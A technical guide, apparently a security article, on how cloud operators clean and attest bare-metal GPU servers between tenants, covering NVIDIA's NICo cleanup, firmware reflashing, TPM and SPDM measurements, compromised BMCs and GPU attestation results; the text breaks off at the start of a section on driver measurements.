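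**Storage.** Most AI servers use NVMe drives, a fast kind of solid-state drive. Scout tells each drive to do a cryptographic erase, which makes its contents unreadable by discarding the key that encrypts them. If the drive allows it, Scout then deletes its namespaces, which an operating system treats as separate disks, and creates a new namespace. The drive's own firmware carries out the erase and reports the result, so altered firmware could report an erase that never happened.

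Some Dell servers need extra steps because their boot drives sit behind a separate controller. NICo has to unlock the server's BMC, reset the controller, let Scout clean, create a new boot volume and lock the BMC again. If the job stops partway, the BMC could still be unlocked, so the operator should confirm that it is locked before admitting a new tenant.

**Host memory.** This step passes if Scout finds that the UEFI setting MemoryOverwriteRequestControl is 1, which sets the firmware to clear the host's memory when the server restarts. NICo restarts the server after Scout finishes, which should trigger the clearing. Scout checks only the setting and relies on the UEFI firmware to clear the memory.

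**InfiniBand.** Many AI clusters connect their GPU servers with InfiniBand, a fast network that uses partition keys to control which machines can communicate. A leftover key could connect a new tenant's server to the previous tenant's other machines. NVIDIA's *Instance and Fabric Issues* lists unexpected keys and a "cleanup pending" alert among the signs of a problem. The fast links between GPUs can also delay a release when the controller still shows the server in the previous tenant's group.

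**Firmware settings.** A restart applies any pending UEFI changes. If they fail repeatedly, NICo marks the server as failed, then continues automatically once the BMC reports that the settings are correct. NICo also clears the TPM on servers that support remote clearing, which removes keys the tenant stored there. On other servers, someone has to clear it by hand.

**Inventory.** The last check uses the hardware list from the baseline. Version 2.1 added a health alert for missing GPUs.

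If an NVMe drive fails to erase, NICo itself keeps the server out of the pool. If an older hard disk fails to erase, NVIDIA tells the operator to keep the server out. NVIDIA's checklist also lets a server return without a successful erase if there is "an approved exception", so an auditor should ask to see the exceptions.

Scout can't send an error report if it fails to detect the hardware or can't reach NICo. In those cases, NVIDIA's *Common Mitigations* directs operators to Scout's log on the server, which they can read over the serial console.

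If a server gets stuck, the operator has to find and fix the blocked step rather than delete the server from NICo's database and add it again. NVIDIA's *Force Deleting and Rebuilding Hosts* warns that forced deletion skips all cleanup and that the tenant's operating system could still be running.

### GPU memory and GPU firmware

NVIDIA lists secure erasure of GPU memory between tenants among NICo's key capabilities, but the detailed documents don't describe a step that does it. Scout's cleanup report has fields for NVMe drives, hard disks, host memory, the memory-overwrite setting and InfiniBand, but none for GPU memory or GPU firmware.

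Newer documents don't close this gap. The lifecycle overview covers drives, the memory-overwrite request, InfiniBand, the TPM, attestation and firmware, but not GPU memory. Version 2.1 adds the missing-GPU alert and a firmware catalogue that operators can edit without reinstalling NICo, but its notes don't mention erasing GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* summarise version 2.2, the current release, as expanding provisioning, rack operations, health history and administration.

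NICo may still clear GPU memory without reporting it. Restarting a server or loading a GPU driver can clear it on some systems, although a restart doesn't necessarily cut the power to the GPUs. An auditor who has only the cleanup report can't tell whether the previous tenant's model or data is still in memory.

The simplest remedy is to turn the server off completely, since GPU memory loses its contents without power. For sites that require it, NVIDIA lists a manual procedure called a "full AC drain", in which the operator disconnects the server from mains power. An operator could also run a program that overwrites the GPU's memory and save its output as evidence. Overwriting is easier to automate, but an ordinary program can't reach memory that the GPU's firmware reserves.

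The same omission appears outside NVIDIA. A Red Hat feature request for device cleaning in OpenStack explicitly puts GPU memory out of scope. It does require that a device become unavailable if its cleaning fails, which is the right rule for GPUs too.

NICo does more with GPU firmware than the cleanup report suggests. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware Updates*, NICo can update GPU firmware if the operator's firmware list covers GPUs for that server model. However, automatic host firmware updates are off by default, and NICo decides what to update by comparing version numbers.

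The lifecycle overview also includes "firmware integrity revalidation" between tenants. The corresponding check in the cleanup instructions is that host and DPU firmware match the site's default version or that an approved update is in progress. A version match is a weaker check than "integrity" implies. NVIDIA lists reflashing the whole firmware bundle among the manual procedures that operators should apply "only when required by site policy".

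NVIDIA's general guidance to cloud partners is that all firmware should be in a known good state at every handoff. NICo's default settings are less strict, so an operator can't meet that standard just by installing NICo and accepting them. NVIDIA also makes clear that NICo is optional, so a tenant needs to ask what cleaning an operator does, whichever software it uses.

### Blocking, repairing or reflashing

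There are three main ways to keep a tenant's firmware changes from reaching the next tenant. The operator can block firmware writes during the rental, compare the firmware with the baseline afterwards and repair what differs, or reflash everything.

Blocking adds no delay or wear at handoff. NICo locks the UEFI settings while a tenant has the server and closes the host's local route to the BMC. The DPU's restricted mode provides similar protection for the DPU. However, a block protects only the parts it covers, and a bare-metal tenant needs direct access to the GPUs. A flaw in the lock could also let a tenant bypass it. According to NVIDIA, NICo runs no software in the tenant's operating system and doesn't attest servers during a rental. The operator therefore might not learn of a bypass until the server comes back, if at all.

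Comparing and repairing takes longer but leaves healthy components unchanged. NICo's scheduler looks for servers whose firmware differs from the baseline and starts updates within limits the operator sets. By default, NICo flashes at most 16 components or servers at once and waits an hour before retrying a failed host update. A server is unavailable to tenants during an update.

Restoring firmware only when a comparison finds a difference leaves in place any change the comparison can't detect. Cloudborne's altered BMC firmware differed from the original by one bit, so a check of version numbers could have missed it. IBM's decision to reflash even BMCs that reported the current version therefore made sense. A check of signed hashes would catch the change, provided that the measurement covers the altered part and isn't made by the altered firmware itself.

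In NICo, only a difference in a DPU's network firmware automatically triggers an update. NICo checks the DPU's BMC, UEFI and root-of-trust firmware when it reinstalls the DPU. If a tenant downgraded the UEFI firmware without changing the network firmware, NICo would not automatically update the DPU. The operator can look for such cases with NICo's command for listing DPU versions, or reinstall the DPU at every handoff.

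Reflashing everything takes the most time, but the operator doesn't have to work out what has changed. On a DGX B200, NVIDIA's estimates for the two trays total 96 minutes if the operator reflashes them one after the other. That is about 1% of the server's time if it changes tenants weekly, and nearly 7% if it changes tenants daily.

The actual delay is longer because the operator has to do more than send the files. For one DGX system, NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* describes a single GPU-tray package that updates the VBIOS, the NVSwitches, the root-of-trust chips and a programmable chip in parallel. According to NVIDIA's instructions for a similar system, the operator then has to wait for a background copy to finish before cutting the mains power, which also clears GPU memory. A rack-scale system needs more packages. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists ten, including separate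 ones for the DPU, network cards, switches and power shelves.

Daily reflashing is unlikely to wear out the flash chips that hold UEFI firmware. These chips commonly last about 100,000 erase cycles, and a server reflashed every day for five years would use fewer than 2,000. Some denser kinds of flash last only a few thousand cycles, so an operator who plans to reflash daily should check the ratings of the flash in the BMC and the drives.

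Failed updates are a more serious drawback of reflashing. NVIDIA warns that some direct jumps between VBIOS versions might fail, so the operator has to install an intermediate version first. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* describes an update that fails if the server is off, because the BMC then doesn't list the GPU board. Neither problem suggests tampering, but both can keep a healthy server out of use. Operators who reflash more often will see more of these failures.

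Reflashing can also leave a tenant's settings in place. When NICo updates the BMC on a Supermicro server, it uses the manufacturer's options for preserving existing settings. This spares the operator from configuring the BMC again during routine maintenance, but after a hostile tenant it could preserve an extra account or a weakened protection. The operator should restore the settings from the baseline after the reflash and then read them back.

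The hardest problem is that compromised firmware might fake its own update. NICo communicates with BMCs only through Redfish, a standard management interface that the BMC itself provides. NICo sends new firmware to the BMC, which writes it to flash and then reports the version it is running. A compromised BMC could discard the new firmware and report the new version anyway. Updates to the GPU tray also go through a BMC, so one compromised BMC could interfere with several components.

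Without an independent check, the only evidence that a reflash succeeded is the BMC's own report. An operator can avoid relying on that report by writing the flash through hardware that the suspect firmware doesn't control, or by requesting a signed measurement from a separate root-of-trust chip after the update. A chip that checks the BMC's firmware before it runs could also refuse an altered image, though it might accept an old genuine one.

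It makes sense for most operators to block writes wherever the hardware allows it, measure every component that can produce a signed measurement, and repair any that fail. At every bare-metal handoff, they should also reflash the BMC and other components that can't be measured independently, preferably through hardware that those components don't control. A full reflash is worth the time after a suspicious tenant or before a customer with an especially valuable model.

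When NICo decommissions a server that is leaving the site for good, it cleans the server more thoroughly than even a full reflash by its ordinary methods would. It resets the UEFI settings and installs a plain software image on every DPU. Operators could take the same steps for a handoff that worries them, but they would then have to repeat the server's discovery and configuration.

### What large operators say they do

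Amazon relies heavily on blocking firmware writes. It says a security chip on the motherboard of its Nitro servers controls access to the flash that holds firmware, so software on the host can't rewrite it. Oracle says it uses a dedicated root-of-trust card to wipe and reinstall a server's firmware before a new customer receives it. This is close to what IBM promised after Cloudborne, with the advantage that separate hardware writes the firmware.

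These statements describe the host server better than they describe its accelerators. A tenant should ask Amazon and Oracle whether the same protection covers the GPUs, the GPU switches and every network card, since each has its own firmware.

Google and Microsoft also build security hardware. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* mentions Google's Titan chips, which serve as a root of trust, and Microsoft's emphasis on designing its own silicon. A root of trust can help detect or reject altered firmware, but a tenant can't infer from its presence whether the operator checks GPU firmware between customers or what happens when a check fails.

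Specialist GPU clouds have the most reason to be explicit about how they clean servers between tenants. Eclypsium names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Voltage Park and Corvex among the companies that promote bare metal for AI because of its speed, and bare-metal tenants have the deepest access to a server. Eclypsium also advertises that one specialist cloud uses its product to secure servers between tenants. This suggests that at least one such cloud includes firmware when it prepares a server for the next tenant, though the evidence comes from the company selling the product.

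A prospective tenant can learn more from a recent cleanup record than from a general description of security hardware. The record should identify the server, give the result for each component, show whether the operator cleared GPU memory and list any exceptions. For manual procedures, NVIDIA already asks operators to record the server's identifier, the reason, who did the work and the evidence for returning the server to use.

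## Checking the host, its management controller and its network cards

A cleaning record lists what the operator did to a server. To confirm which firmware and settings the server has afterwards, the operator needs signed reports from the hardware. The host's report comes from its TPM. Network cards and DPUs use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard that lets a device prove its identity and report measurements. The BMC usually collects the SPDM reports, but a previous tenant might have altered the BMC itself.

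### TPM registers

A TPM updates a platform configuration register (PCR) by replacing its value with the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement, according to *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* from TianoCore, the open-source project behind the reference UEFI firmware. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash that multiplies the old value by 10, adds the new measurement, squares the result, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 0. The machine loads a driver with measurement 4, then a bootloader with measurement 7.

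1. **Driver:** 0 × 10 + 4 = 4, and 4² = 16. The register now holds 16.
2. **Bootloader:** 16 × 10 + 7 = 167, and 167² = 27,889, which leaves a remainder of 50. The register now holds 50.

If the bootloader came first, the register would go to 49 and then to 81, so the same measurements in a different order give a different result.

Suppose a tenant has replaced the driver with a malicious one whose measurement is 5. The register goes to 25 and then to 89, but the operator expects 50. The malicious driver is already running, but it can't delete its measurement because the TPM has no command for that. It can only add another measurement that brings the register back to 50. This is easy with the toy hash, which has only 97 possible values, and a measurement of 10 works. A SHA-256 register has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that leads to a chosen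 one.

If software could reset the register without restarting the machine, it could then replace the record of what ran with a clean one. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, sets requirements to prevent this in *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023). On the devices it covers, software alone must not be able to reset a device's measurements separately from the system they describe. Debug modes should be able to add measurements but not erase them.

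### NICo's host check

If the operator has turned attestation on, NICo checks a host when it first joins a site and again after each tenant releases it. The host boots from the discovery image, which contains Scout, and NVIDIA says the check is meant to verify that this image stays the same between boots. The check covers the UEFI firmware and the discovery image, but not the operating system that the next tenant will install.

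1. Scout contacts NICo and sends the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key, which identifies that particular chip.
2. NICo replies with a challenge.
3. Scout has the TPM solve the challenge, then returns the solution with the register values.
4. NICo checks the solution. It also checks the TPM's certificate against an issuer's certificate that an administrator installed beforehand.
5. NICo finds the server's profile, which consists of its maker, product name and BIOS version. It compares the registers with the sets of approved values for that profile, which NVIDIA calls bundles.
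6. If a bundle matches, NICo gives Scout the credentials it needs for all further communication. If none matches, Scout gets no credentials and tries again every minute for up to ten years.

Without the credentials, Scout can do little more than repeat the first call, so the server can't move on to the later stages of cleanup. Because erasure is one of those stages, a server that fails here probably still holds the previous tenant's data, and staff should handle its drives on that assumption.

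In the fourth step, NICo can list the TPMs that have no matching issuer certificate, usually with a download link, but NVIDIA deliberately leaves the download to an administrator, who has to judge whether the source is reputable. If a forged issuer certificate were installed, a program imitating a TPM could report any register values and still pass.

Using the BIOS version to choose the profile creates a problem with downgrades. Suppose an operator has moved its servers from version 5 to version 7, and a tenant puts version 5 back on one of them. NICo then looks for bundles in the version 5 profile, and one that an administrator approved years ago could still match. NICo's separate comparison of firmware versions may catch the downgrade, but the operator should also retire old bundles, which administrators can do by changing each bundle's state by hand.

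When a server gets stuck, its status narrows down the cause. "WaitingForMeasurements" means Scout has sent nothing, perhaps because the discovery image didn't start. "MeasurementsCAValidationFailed" means NICo has no issuer certificate for the TPM. "PendingBundle" means the values arrived but match no bundle, and NICo can show the closest one. "PendingBundle" deserves a security investigation, although an ordinary firmware update can also cause it.

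### Approving the first values

NICo relies on trust on first use, so a new site has no bundles and every server fails until an administrator sets an approval rule or creates a bundle. There are several ways to do this:

- **Promote a report.** An administrator turns a stored report into a bundle.
- **Approve once.** NICo makes a bundle from the next unmatched report for a chosen machine or profile.
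- **Approve persistently.** NICo makes a new bundle whenever a report doesn't match. The rule can cover a machine, a profile or every machine at the site.
- **Import from another site.** The operator exports approved values from one site and loads them at another.

Promoting a report is the safest of these because someone can examine the values first. With persistent approval, the check does little more than record values, because a server with altered UEFI firmware would get its own bundle and pass. The bundle belongs to the profile, so other servers of the same model with the same alteration would also pass, even if the operator later removed the rule. The stored reports would still help an investigator determine when the firmware changed.

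NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice for a new site includes a persistent rule of this kind, which it calls "accept anything". It applies to every machine and makes bundles only from registers 0, 3, 5 and 6. NVIDIA warns that the rule does not enforce specific register values and advises caution. The rule is also the quickest way to get a stuck site working, so an auditor should check whether anyone removed it afterwards.

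### What the Dell log shows

NVIDIA's sample log from a Dell server shows what those four registers leave out.

| Register | Contents in the Dell log | In the sample rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Earliest firmware code and its version | Yes |
| 1 | Boot order and platform settings | No |
| 2 | 29 UEFI drivers | No |
| 3 | A separator only | Yes |
| 4 | Programs run before the operating system, including the Scout image | No |
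| 5 | A separator and the handover from UEFI to the operating system | Yes |
| 6 | A separator only | Yes |
| 7 | Secure Boot off, its keys and lists, and memory access protection off | No |
| 8–10 | Name of the chosen boot program, load options and a short marker | No |
| 11 | Kernel, startup files, command line and other parts of the boot image | No |

A separator is a marker that the firmware adds between two phases of startup. It doesn't identify any code or setting. Registers 3 and 6 can be more informative on other machines. According to *PCR Boot Events*, from the documentation for the open-source networking program strongSwan, they usually record the settings of add-in cards' startup firmware and events such as waking from sleep.

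In the Dell log, only one of the four registers, register 0, identifies firmware code. Someone could replace a UEFI driver, alter the Scout image or change the Secure Boot setting without affecting any of the four. Even if register 0 changed, NICo would accept the new value because the rule approves it automatically.

Register 7 shows why a valid signature isn't enough. A TPM would sign this server's values correctly even though both protections are off. The register holds only a hash, so to see either problem, an administrator has to read the event log, which lists everything that went into the registers.

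The verifier can detect an edited log by replaying it through the extend rule and comparing the result with the signed register. If someone had changed "off" to "on" in the log, the replay would end at a different value. Operators should run this check, and read the settings, for the first server of each model before they approve its bundle.

Checking every register would cause many false alarms, because some values change often. NVIDIA advises operators to study past reports and choose registers that are relevant and stable. On a server like this Dell, registers 0, 2, 4, 7 and 11 would be a sensible minimum for a handoff, because they cover the firmware, the drivers, the Scout image and the two protections. Register 11 will change with each new Scout image, but the operator knows when that happens and can approve the new value from a test machine. Register 1 is worth adding if the boot order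 stays the same.

Measured boot leaves most of the server unchecked, even with well-chosen registers. NVIDIA says it is not suitable for monitoring firmware outside UEFI, which excludes the main firmware of the BMC, GPUs and network cards. NICo's DPUs can't use measured boot because they have no TPM. NVIDIA describes UEFI code on the server doing the measuring, so an operator should find out whether fixed code in each server model measures the UEFI firmware before that firmware runs.

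### Reports from network cards and DPUs

SPDM covers some of the parts the TPM misses. NVIDIA supports it on ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 DPU and its newest GPU switch chip. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a design for the company's own data centres that works with SPDM, as well as with TPMs and Redfish.

A BlueField DPU has its own BMC, separate from the server's. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes how to collect the DPU's reports through that BMC.

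1. The verifier logs in to the BMC and asks which components can attest.
2. It downloads the certificate chain for each component.
3. It requests signed measurements and includes a 32-byte nonce that it has just generated.
4. The BMC replies with a task number and collects the report over an internal management link.
5. The verifier checks the task until it finishes, then downloads the report. It checks the signature and the nonce and compares the measurements with the reference values.

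The BlueField BMC offers reports from two components. A security controller inside the DPU covers the DPU's Arm processors and network hardware, and a separate root-of-trust chip covers the DPU's BMC. An operator can therefore get signed evidence about a DPU even though it has no TPM. The BMC also logs each request for measurements, so an auditor can check that the operator asked for them at a handoff.

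NICo can collect this evidence too. NVIDIA's *endpoints reference* lists the Redfish calls NICo uses to find components, fetch their certificates and request signed measurements. A tenant should still ask for the results, because collecting a report doesn't mean it has been compared with the baseline.

The Open Compute Project requires some important features that SPDM leaves optional. Devices must answer challenges with a signature, support SPDM 1.2 or later, and always return fresh measurements. A nonce proves that the device has just signed the report, but not that the measurements are fresh, because the device might have computed them when it last reset. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists SPDM 1.1, challenges and signed measurements for its network devices, but doesn't mention the freshness capability. Resetting the device shortly before the check reduces the doubt about whether its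 measurements are current.

Some products that support SPDM don't sign their reports. The MA35D, a video-processing card from AMD's Xilinx line, can measure ten firmware components, including the backup copies. But Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* notes that the card supports neither signatures nor challenges, so a compromised BMC could change the measurements on their way to the verifier. When an accelerator's data sheet lists SPDM, the buyer should ask whether the measurements are signed.

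### Code, settings and debug state

The Open Compute Project requires measurements to include all code and settings that affect a device's security, and to leave out details that change often without affecting security, because those would cause healthy devices to fail verification. NVIDIA's newest network cards come fairly close to meeting these requirements. The table summarises the main entries in version 1.3.0 of NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*.

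| Measurement | What it covers | Does NVIDIA publish a reference value? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the security controller firmware and network firmware | Code | Yes |
| Four hashes of firmware configuration | Settings from NVIDIA and the server maker | Yes |
| Firmware versions and security versions | Which release is installed | Yes |
| Hash of the hardware configuration | Hardware settings common to the model | Yes |
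| Hash of the individual card's hardware configuration | Hardware settings of one card | No |
| Debug token status | Whether someone has unlocked debugging functions | Yes, with every bit clear |
| Minimum security versions | The oldest firmware security levels that the card allows | No |

The four configuration hashes improve on the ConnectX-7's reference file, which covers no settings. But NVIDIA publishes one set of values for many cards, so the hashes probably describe the configuration supplied with the firmware, not every option an administrator can change later. The operator should still read back settings such as SR-IOV.

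The debug status measurement shows whether a debug token is in use and whether anyone has applied one since the last reset. Resetting the card clears the record of earlier tokens, so after a tenancy the operator should request this measurement before the reset and the full set of measurements afterwards. Cards that use measurement version 1.1.0 don't report debug status, and the same entry is reserved.

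NVIDIA publishes no reference value for the minimum security versions, which can differ between cards, but an operator can set its own. If its baseline requires a minimum of 4 and a card reports 3, the card might still accept an old release with a known vulnerability, even though its current firmware is correct.

### What a compromised BMC can do

NVIDIA's security researchers have shown how serious a compromised BMC can be. In August 2023, they presented a study of MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware, in the DEF CON talk *Breaking BMC*. Servers from many manufacturers use this firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the team worked without source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits.

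One of the vulnerabilities let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. The researchers also used the BMC to access the host's operating system without a password. In another test, they wrote to the host's firmware flash through the BMC and turned off Secure Boot. AMI fixed the vulnerabilities after NVIDIA reported them. NVIDIA advises operators to keep BMCs on isolated networks, update them quickly and watch their logs for changes in firmware, configuration and logins.

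The host check described above could catch the change to Secure Boot, because register 7 would have a different value. But a site using NVIDIA's sample approval rule would miss the change.

Attackers also exploit BMC flaws in practice. In 2025, a MegaRAC flaw became the first BMC vulnerability on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (Moore, 2026, *Lights Out*). The flaw let attackers bypass the login to Redfish, the interface verifiers use to collect SPDM reports.

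One of NVIDIA's design principles for NICo is that all monitoring of a machine must be out-of-band, meaning that it doesn't go through the host's operating system. This is a good defence against a tenant who controls the host, but it makes the operator more dependent on accurate reports from the BMC.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers the switch trays in GB200 racks, explains that only the attesting chips can use their signing keys. The BMC relays their reports but can't change a measurement without invalidating the signature. The verifier can rule out old reports only if it chooses the nonce itself, but one interface to these trays makes the nonce optional and has the BMC generate it if the verifier doesn't.

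A compromised BMC still has several ways to mislead the operator:

- **It can leave a device off the list.** A verifier that checks only the listed devices would find nothing wrong. The operator needs to compare the list with the parts in the baseline, including parts that can't attest.
- **It can delay a report indefinitely.** From outside, this looks the same as a slow or broken device. The verifier should set a time limit and count a missing report as a failure.
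- **It can supply a report from another device.** If the BMC can reach a clean card elsewhere, that card could sign the verifier's nonce. The operator can prevent this by recording each device's certificate on arrival and accepting only that one.
- **It can falsify anything unsigned.** NICo reads firmware versions, UEFI settings, BMC accounts and the Secure Boot setting through Redfish, and no device signs those answers. The operator can compare the Secure Boot setting with register 7, which reaches NICo through Scout instead.

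The Open Compute Project allows the verifier to run in the host processor, in a trusted BMC or in a separate service. If a tenant has compromised the BMC that runs the verifier, that BMC can report that everything passed. A separate machine is therefore a better choice for checks between tenants.

The BMC's firmware also needs an independent check. In the GB200 switch tray, a separate root-of-trust chip measures the BMC's firmware and signs the result, as on the BlueField DPU. The tray's root-of-trust chips cover both copies of each component's firmware in flash, so restoring the main copy would not hide an altered backup.

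Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that faked a BMC firmware upgrade and stayed in place. It was found in 2021 on HPE's iLO 4 management controllers. A signed hash of the firmware from a separate chip could have exposed it.

A BMC with a correct firmware hash can still have unsafe accounts or settings. Moore also found that on several generations of one manufacturer's BMCs, a malicious configuration file could give an attacker lasting control without any change to the firmware, even after a reset. After a hostile tenancy, the operator should therefore replace the BMC's entire stored configuration along with its firmware.

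## Checking the GPU

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can sign reports about their own firmware, so an operator doesn't have to rely on the BMC to find out what they are running. The GPU driver fetches the report but, like a BMC relaying one, can't alter it undetected. NVIDIA has published few details of how the GPU makes the report. The fullest public account is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, which Zhongshu Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University released in 2025 and revised for the MLSys conference in 2026. They studied H100 GPUs by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, the part of the GPU driver that runs in the core of the operating system. They couldn't inspect the GPU's firmware, so they inferred some steps from patents, talks and forum posts.

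### From a fused key to a signed report

The GPU starts in stages, much as the host does. According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, the chain begins with a separate root-of-trust chip, if the board has one. It continues through three controllers inside the H100: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor, and SEC2, a security controller. The separate chip and the FSP's built-in code both check the FSP's firmware. The FSP then checks the firmware that the driver sends for the GPU System Processor. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish where SEC2's firmware comes from, but they expect it goes through a similar check.

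These checks reject firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, but they accept old signed releases. They also don't stop a host administrator from changing the GPU's security settings. The operator needs a signed report to learn which genuine release a GPU is running.

The report depends on a device identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture. Fuses are tiny components that can change only once, so the key is permanent, and it is different in every GPU. Only a security controller inside the GPU can read it. The GPU signs its reports with another key, the attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware:

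attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

Changing one bit of the measured firmware gives a different attestation key, so altered firmware can't use the approved version's key, even on the same GPU. The attestation key's certificate also contains a fingerprint of the firmware, the FWID, which the verifier compares with the report. On NVIDIA's GB200, the FWID is a measurement of the first replaceable code that the FSP runs, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*.

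It isn't clear which controller produces the report, because NVIDIA's patents name SEC2 and an NVIDIA presentation names the FSP. Gu and colleagues note that the GPU's security design relies on both being trustworthy, so the answer makes no difference to someone checking a report.

A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for two NVIDIA authorities, one for the GPU's design and one that certifies individual chips. Below them are a certificate for the particular GPU and one for its attestation key. NVIDIA's verifier rejects the chain if the GPU supplies more or fewer than five certificates.

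A complete check has six steps.

1. The verifier generates a 32-byte nonce, and the driver passes it to the GPU.
2. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and 64 measurement records. Each record has an index number and a value.
3. The verifier follows the GPU's certificates up to NVIDIA's root, compares the FWID with the report, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
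4. It checks the report's signature and the nonce.
5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions, downloads the manifest for each, and checks the manifests' signatures and certificates in the same way.
6. It compares the records with the manifests, index by index.

The revocation checks use OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol), a standard way to ask an issuer whether a certificate is still good. Each OCSP request has its own nonce, so an attacker can't replay an old "good" answer after the issuer revokes the certificate.

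Suppose the VBIOS manifest has an active value at index 2 and the driver manifest has one at index 5. The verifier compares record 2 with the VBIOS manifest and record 5 with the driver manifest. If both manifests had an active value at index 5, the check would fail because it would be unclear which value to use. If neither manifest has an active value at an index, the verifier has nothing to compare that record with.

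The security company CENSUS tested this process on H100s in confidential virtual machines on Google Cloud and found that the main steps worked as expected. It also found that customers can't independently verify the firmware that the rest of the chain depends on, so they still have to trust NVIDIA even when a GPU passes.

### Reading a result claim by claim

The verifier issues its result as a list of claims. Intel's Trust Authority service can combine checks of Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. The table explains the main claims, using the definitions in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*.

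| Claim | Value in the sample | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement match | Success | The measurements match NVIDIA's manifests | Whether the operator has approved this release |
| Nonce match | True | The GPU made the report in answer to this request | Whether it is the GPU the operator expected |
| Secure boot | True | The GPU has its secure boot turned on | The host's own Secure Boot setting |
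| Debug state | Disabled | Debugging functions are off now | Whether someone used them earlier |
| Manifests found | True for both | The verifier could download the driver and VBIOS manifests | Anything about the GPU's condition |
| Versions matched | True for both | Each manifest belongs to the version that the GPU information gives | Whether that version is in the baseline |
| Report signature | True | Nobody has changed the report since the GPU signed it | Whether the firmware has known flaws |

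"Versions matched" means only that the verifier found the right manifest for the installed version, so a GPU with a genuine but outdated VBIOS can satisfy every claim in the table. The operator also has to compare the versions with its own baseline. The versions in Intel's sample are driver 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35.

An overall claim combines the results for all the GPUs in a request. Intel's service accepts up to eight at once, enough for a typical training server. If the server's software submits seven healthy GPUs and omits the eighth, the overall claim can still be true. As with network cards, the operator should count the entries and compare each GPU's unique identifier with the one it recorded when the server arrived.

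A claim can also have no value. In a case on Google Cloud described below, the secure boot and debug state claims were both null, apparently because of a known NVIDIA software issue. A rule that rejects a GPU only when debugging is "enabled" would accept one whose debug state is null. A safer rule requires "disabled" and treats a null as a failure, or as an exception that a person must approve.

In the sample, the certificates for the VBIOS and driver manifests expire in October and December 2027, while the GPU's own certificates last until the year 9999. A GPU that passes now could therefore fail in late 2027 even though nothing on it has changed. NVIDIA advises moving to a newer version when a manifest certificate has expired, so operators should include these dates in their update plans.

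Automated rules also depend on the version of the claims. *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a forum thread, includes an older example in which the claim "index-conflict" is true even though the measurements match. NVIDIA now calls this claim "index-no-conflict", which fits the value better. According to the definitions, the architecture check accepts Ampere or Hopper, yet the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample pass it. An operator should test a rule on real results from each GPU model before using it to admit servers.

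### Tampering, wrong versions and outages

A failed check doesn't always mean someone tampered with the GPU. The numbers in this table are error codes from NVIDIA's remote attestation service.

| Failure | Most likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid report signature (4013) | Tampering or corruption, or a fault in the GPU's software | Save the report and request another; hold the server if it fails again |
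| FWID in the report differs from the certificate (4016) | Report and certificate don't belong together; possible tampering | Hold the server and investigate |
| Wrong nonce (4010) | A replayed report, or a verifier that has mixed up two requests | Repeat with a new nonce |
| Measurements differ, although the versions match | Tampering, a developer mode, an incomplete reset or a legitimate repair | Save the result, cut the power, and test again |
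| Report and driver give different versions | A failed update, or software that is misreporting the version | Reinstall the baseline versions and test again |
| Manifest doesn't exist (5009) | A version that NVIDIA's service doesn't cover | Install a supported version |
| Certificate revoked (5002) | NVIDIA has withdrawn the GPU's certificate or a firmware or driver version | Find out which certificate; replace the GPU or change the version |
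| Can't reach the revocation service or download a manifest (5001, 5008) | Outage or network fault | Retry, and hold the server in the meantime |

Codes 5008 and 5009 look alike, but only 5008 is worth retrying. It means the attestation service couldn't download the manifest, so another attempt may work. Code 5009 means the manifest service responded but had no such file. NVIDIA's *Return Codes* shows that the newer software for running checks locally makes the same distinction, with separate codes for a missing manifest, an internal error in the manifest service and a bad manifest signature. Another code means the attestation results broke the operator's own policy.

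When NVIDIA's remote service returns an error code, the claims are empty, so the operator can't tell from code 5002 which certificate NVIDIA has revoked. A GPU with a revoked certificate needs replacing, whereas a revoked driver certificate only requires a different driver. Running the check locally may show which certificate is at fault, because the current claims give a separate status for the GPU, driver manifest and VBIOS manifest. A revocation with the reason "hold" produces a warning. In the general certificate standard, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift, so the operator should keep the server out of service until NVIDIA explains the hold.

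If measurements don't match, NVIDIA advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and run the check again. If the check still fails, they should stop using the GPU and tell the machine's owner. After a tenancy, the operator should save the failing report before resetting the GPU. The reset could clear the state that caused the mismatch, which is the best evidence of what the tenant did.

An outage of NVIDIA's attestation service can affect a whole fleet. If the service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error without a result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel recommends that software retry. It also strongly recommends an API key for production use, because NVIDIA's service may limit or interrupt requests without one. Local verification removes the call to NVIDIA's attestation service, but it still needs manifests and revocation responses from NVIDIA.

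A server without a verification result should wait, like one that has failed verification, even during an outage. A tenant who controlled part of the operator's network could fake an outage by blocking verification requests, and the operator might then let unchecked servers through.

### What the driver measurement covers

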